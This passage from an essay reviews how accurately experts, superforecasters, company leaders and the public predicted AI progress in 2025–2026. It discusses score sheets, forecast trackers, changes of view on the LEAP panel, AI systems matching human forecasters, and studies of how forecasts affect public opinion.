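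Lifland and colleagues also reported that, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance. The result would favor a forecaster who had given it 40% over them by more than ten to one. They published the failure within days and offered possible explanations. This was a welcome error for people best known for AI 2027, but they had announced the unwelcome delays of 2025 just as openly.

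### Benjamin Todd's score sheet

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by many people with what happened. Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Todd is a LEAP panelist, and in March 2025 he argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

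| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
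| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

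He blames his misses on two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and the result supports his view that AI is moving fast. A survey that collected forecasts before the year's results came in shows less underestimation. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, though 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The AI Futures Project adds that respondents overestimated the year-end SWE-bench score (predicted 88%, actual 81%) but predicted only about half of the AI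 companies' revenue. Forecasters underestimated much else in 2026, but Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

The forecasts failed worst on mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. OpenAI's solution arrived within a year of the panel's report, which favors a forecaster who gave that year a 50% chance over the panel by about eight to one. Todd names the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who made his forecast in July 2025, as one of the few people who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

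### Famous misses and who counts them

Company leaders have a much worse record on a website that tracks well-known predictions. On August 15, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts, of which only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Two other misses came from people who warn about AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.

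The website does not make clear who runs it, and its operators pick the most publicized predictions, which are often the boldest. Grading a vague claim is also partly subjective. They marked Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, while AI 2027 rated its own similar claim, that AI systems would function "more like employees" in 2025, as fairly accurate. All five settled forecasts were claims that AI would achieve something by a certain date. Skeptics who say that AI will not do something soon seldom name a date, so a list like this tends to omit their errors. Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt would be a fair candidate for inclusion.

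The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids this kind of selection by publishing about ten predictions each year and grading all of them a year later. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. Its authors graded their own forecasts, but readers can check each verdict. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be excellent if informed people had given the events a 30% chance and poor if they had given them a 60% chance.

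In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that freely available models would fade away, as clearly wrong. The grader also stated what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes the ratings harder to adjust later.

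Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is only months away. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher gave this about a 6% chance but credited the company for making a prediction.

### Changes of mind on the LEAP panel

LEAP is the best source on whether experts' beliefs have moved, because the same panelists answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They gave probabilities for the level AI would reach by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

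| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) bases its figures for the two groups on the 264 people who answered both times. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and the gap between the groups halved in nine months, but most individuals changed little. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament had produced no comparable change in superforecasters' views on AI risk.

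The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, so they had the most reason to revise their forecasts. But the institute did not vary which panelists saw their past errors, so the survey cannot separate the effect of a bad score from that of better AI. Even the new forecasts dated quickly. The median expert and superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

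LEAP panelists must sometimes predict the panel's own later judgment, which can cause confusion. The AGI question, for instance, was whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. After readers objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported an earlier question of this kind, the institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

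In the spring of 2026, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. The institute asked this only once, so the results don't show whether superforecasters became more or less worried as they came to expect a larger impact from AI.

Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts do allow that comparison, though they did not follow the same people. In 2022, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, that date was 13 years earlier, 2047. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, was 5% both times. This combination of an earlier date and an unchanged risk estimate matches what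 the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had said about themselves.

### Skeptics and enthusiasts a year later

People who publish AGI forecasts have tended to revise them in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks named individuals and finds that only Todd moved his date earlier in 2025, while everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If people were mainly deferring to whoever had the best record, those with good records should have kept their dates while others moved closer to them. The simultaneous shift suggests that they were reacting to the same news about AI, or to one another.

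The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems had probably caught up on the institute's test.

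In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) changed his mind about AI forecasting. A year earlier, he had written that the best models still could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, which he still thinks was probably true then. He had also suspected that language models could not produce new insights, until they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He was impressed, too, that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. He doesn't mention anyone whose correct prediction persuaded him. His incentives had also changed, since he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

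Good Judgment, which sells the work of human superforecasters, had the opposite incentive and did not concede. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compared AI with a frozen set of human forecasts, when superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. The objection is reasonable, and a new contest against teams could test it. In February, the company had made a related complaint about how the institute summarized superforecasters' expectations, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Some individual forecasters were less sure they would keep their lead, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters were the main subject at that summer's prediction market conference.

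Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine *Asterisk*, is a rare example of a reader unsettled by a forecasting record itself. She calls herself a "sensible moderate" by instinct, and parts of Kokotajlo's AI 2027 had struck her as science fiction. Rereading his 2021 essay made her nervous because he had been right before. She asked him how much this should change her mind, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

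His reasons for caution are sound. In the 2021 essay, he foresaw a handful of steps, from text predictors to agents. AI 2027 depends on several more, and he named four: large organizations of AI agents, models that keep learning as they work, new designs, and an intelligence explosion. Suppose the 2021 essay raises a reader's trust in his judgment of each step from 50% to 70%. The chance that all four go as he describes then rises from 6% to 24%, so the reader should still expect at least one to go differently. The danger also depends on institutions, whose behavior he predicted less well in 2021.

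Few committed skeptics had the chance to react as Collier did. According to Understanding AI, many people at a Berkeley conference where Kokotajlo ran a role-playing exercise already expected AGI soon, and fewer thought AI was practically useless.

### Telling the public what forecasters expect

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether AI forecasts affect ordinary people. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly varied the AI timelines participants read about. The dates given for the arrival of AI able to transform the economy ranged from 2026 to 2060.

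In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasts with earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation. They did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses to happen, or their support for retraining programs or a universal basic income (UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*). Participants had no evidence that the forecasters had been right before. Such a record might have made the warnings more persuasive, but the experiment did not test this.

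A public event at Harvard produced a larger shift in views on risk, but the study had no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI rose by 6 percentage points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

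The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of an upward shift. This compares an even chance of moving up or down with the hypothesis that fits the results best, that 83% of those who changed their minds would move up. Nobody had proposed 83% beforehand. Treating every percentage as equally likely at the outset cuts the ratio to about 590 to 1, which is still strong evidence that the increases were not random. But people who go to such an event may be open to persuasion, and some may have given the answer the speakers seemed to want.

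By contrast, the average estimate fell 4 points among the ten attendees who rated themselves most expert on the subject. Two lowered their estimates and none raised them. With only two people changing their estimates, both would have moved down by chance one time in four.
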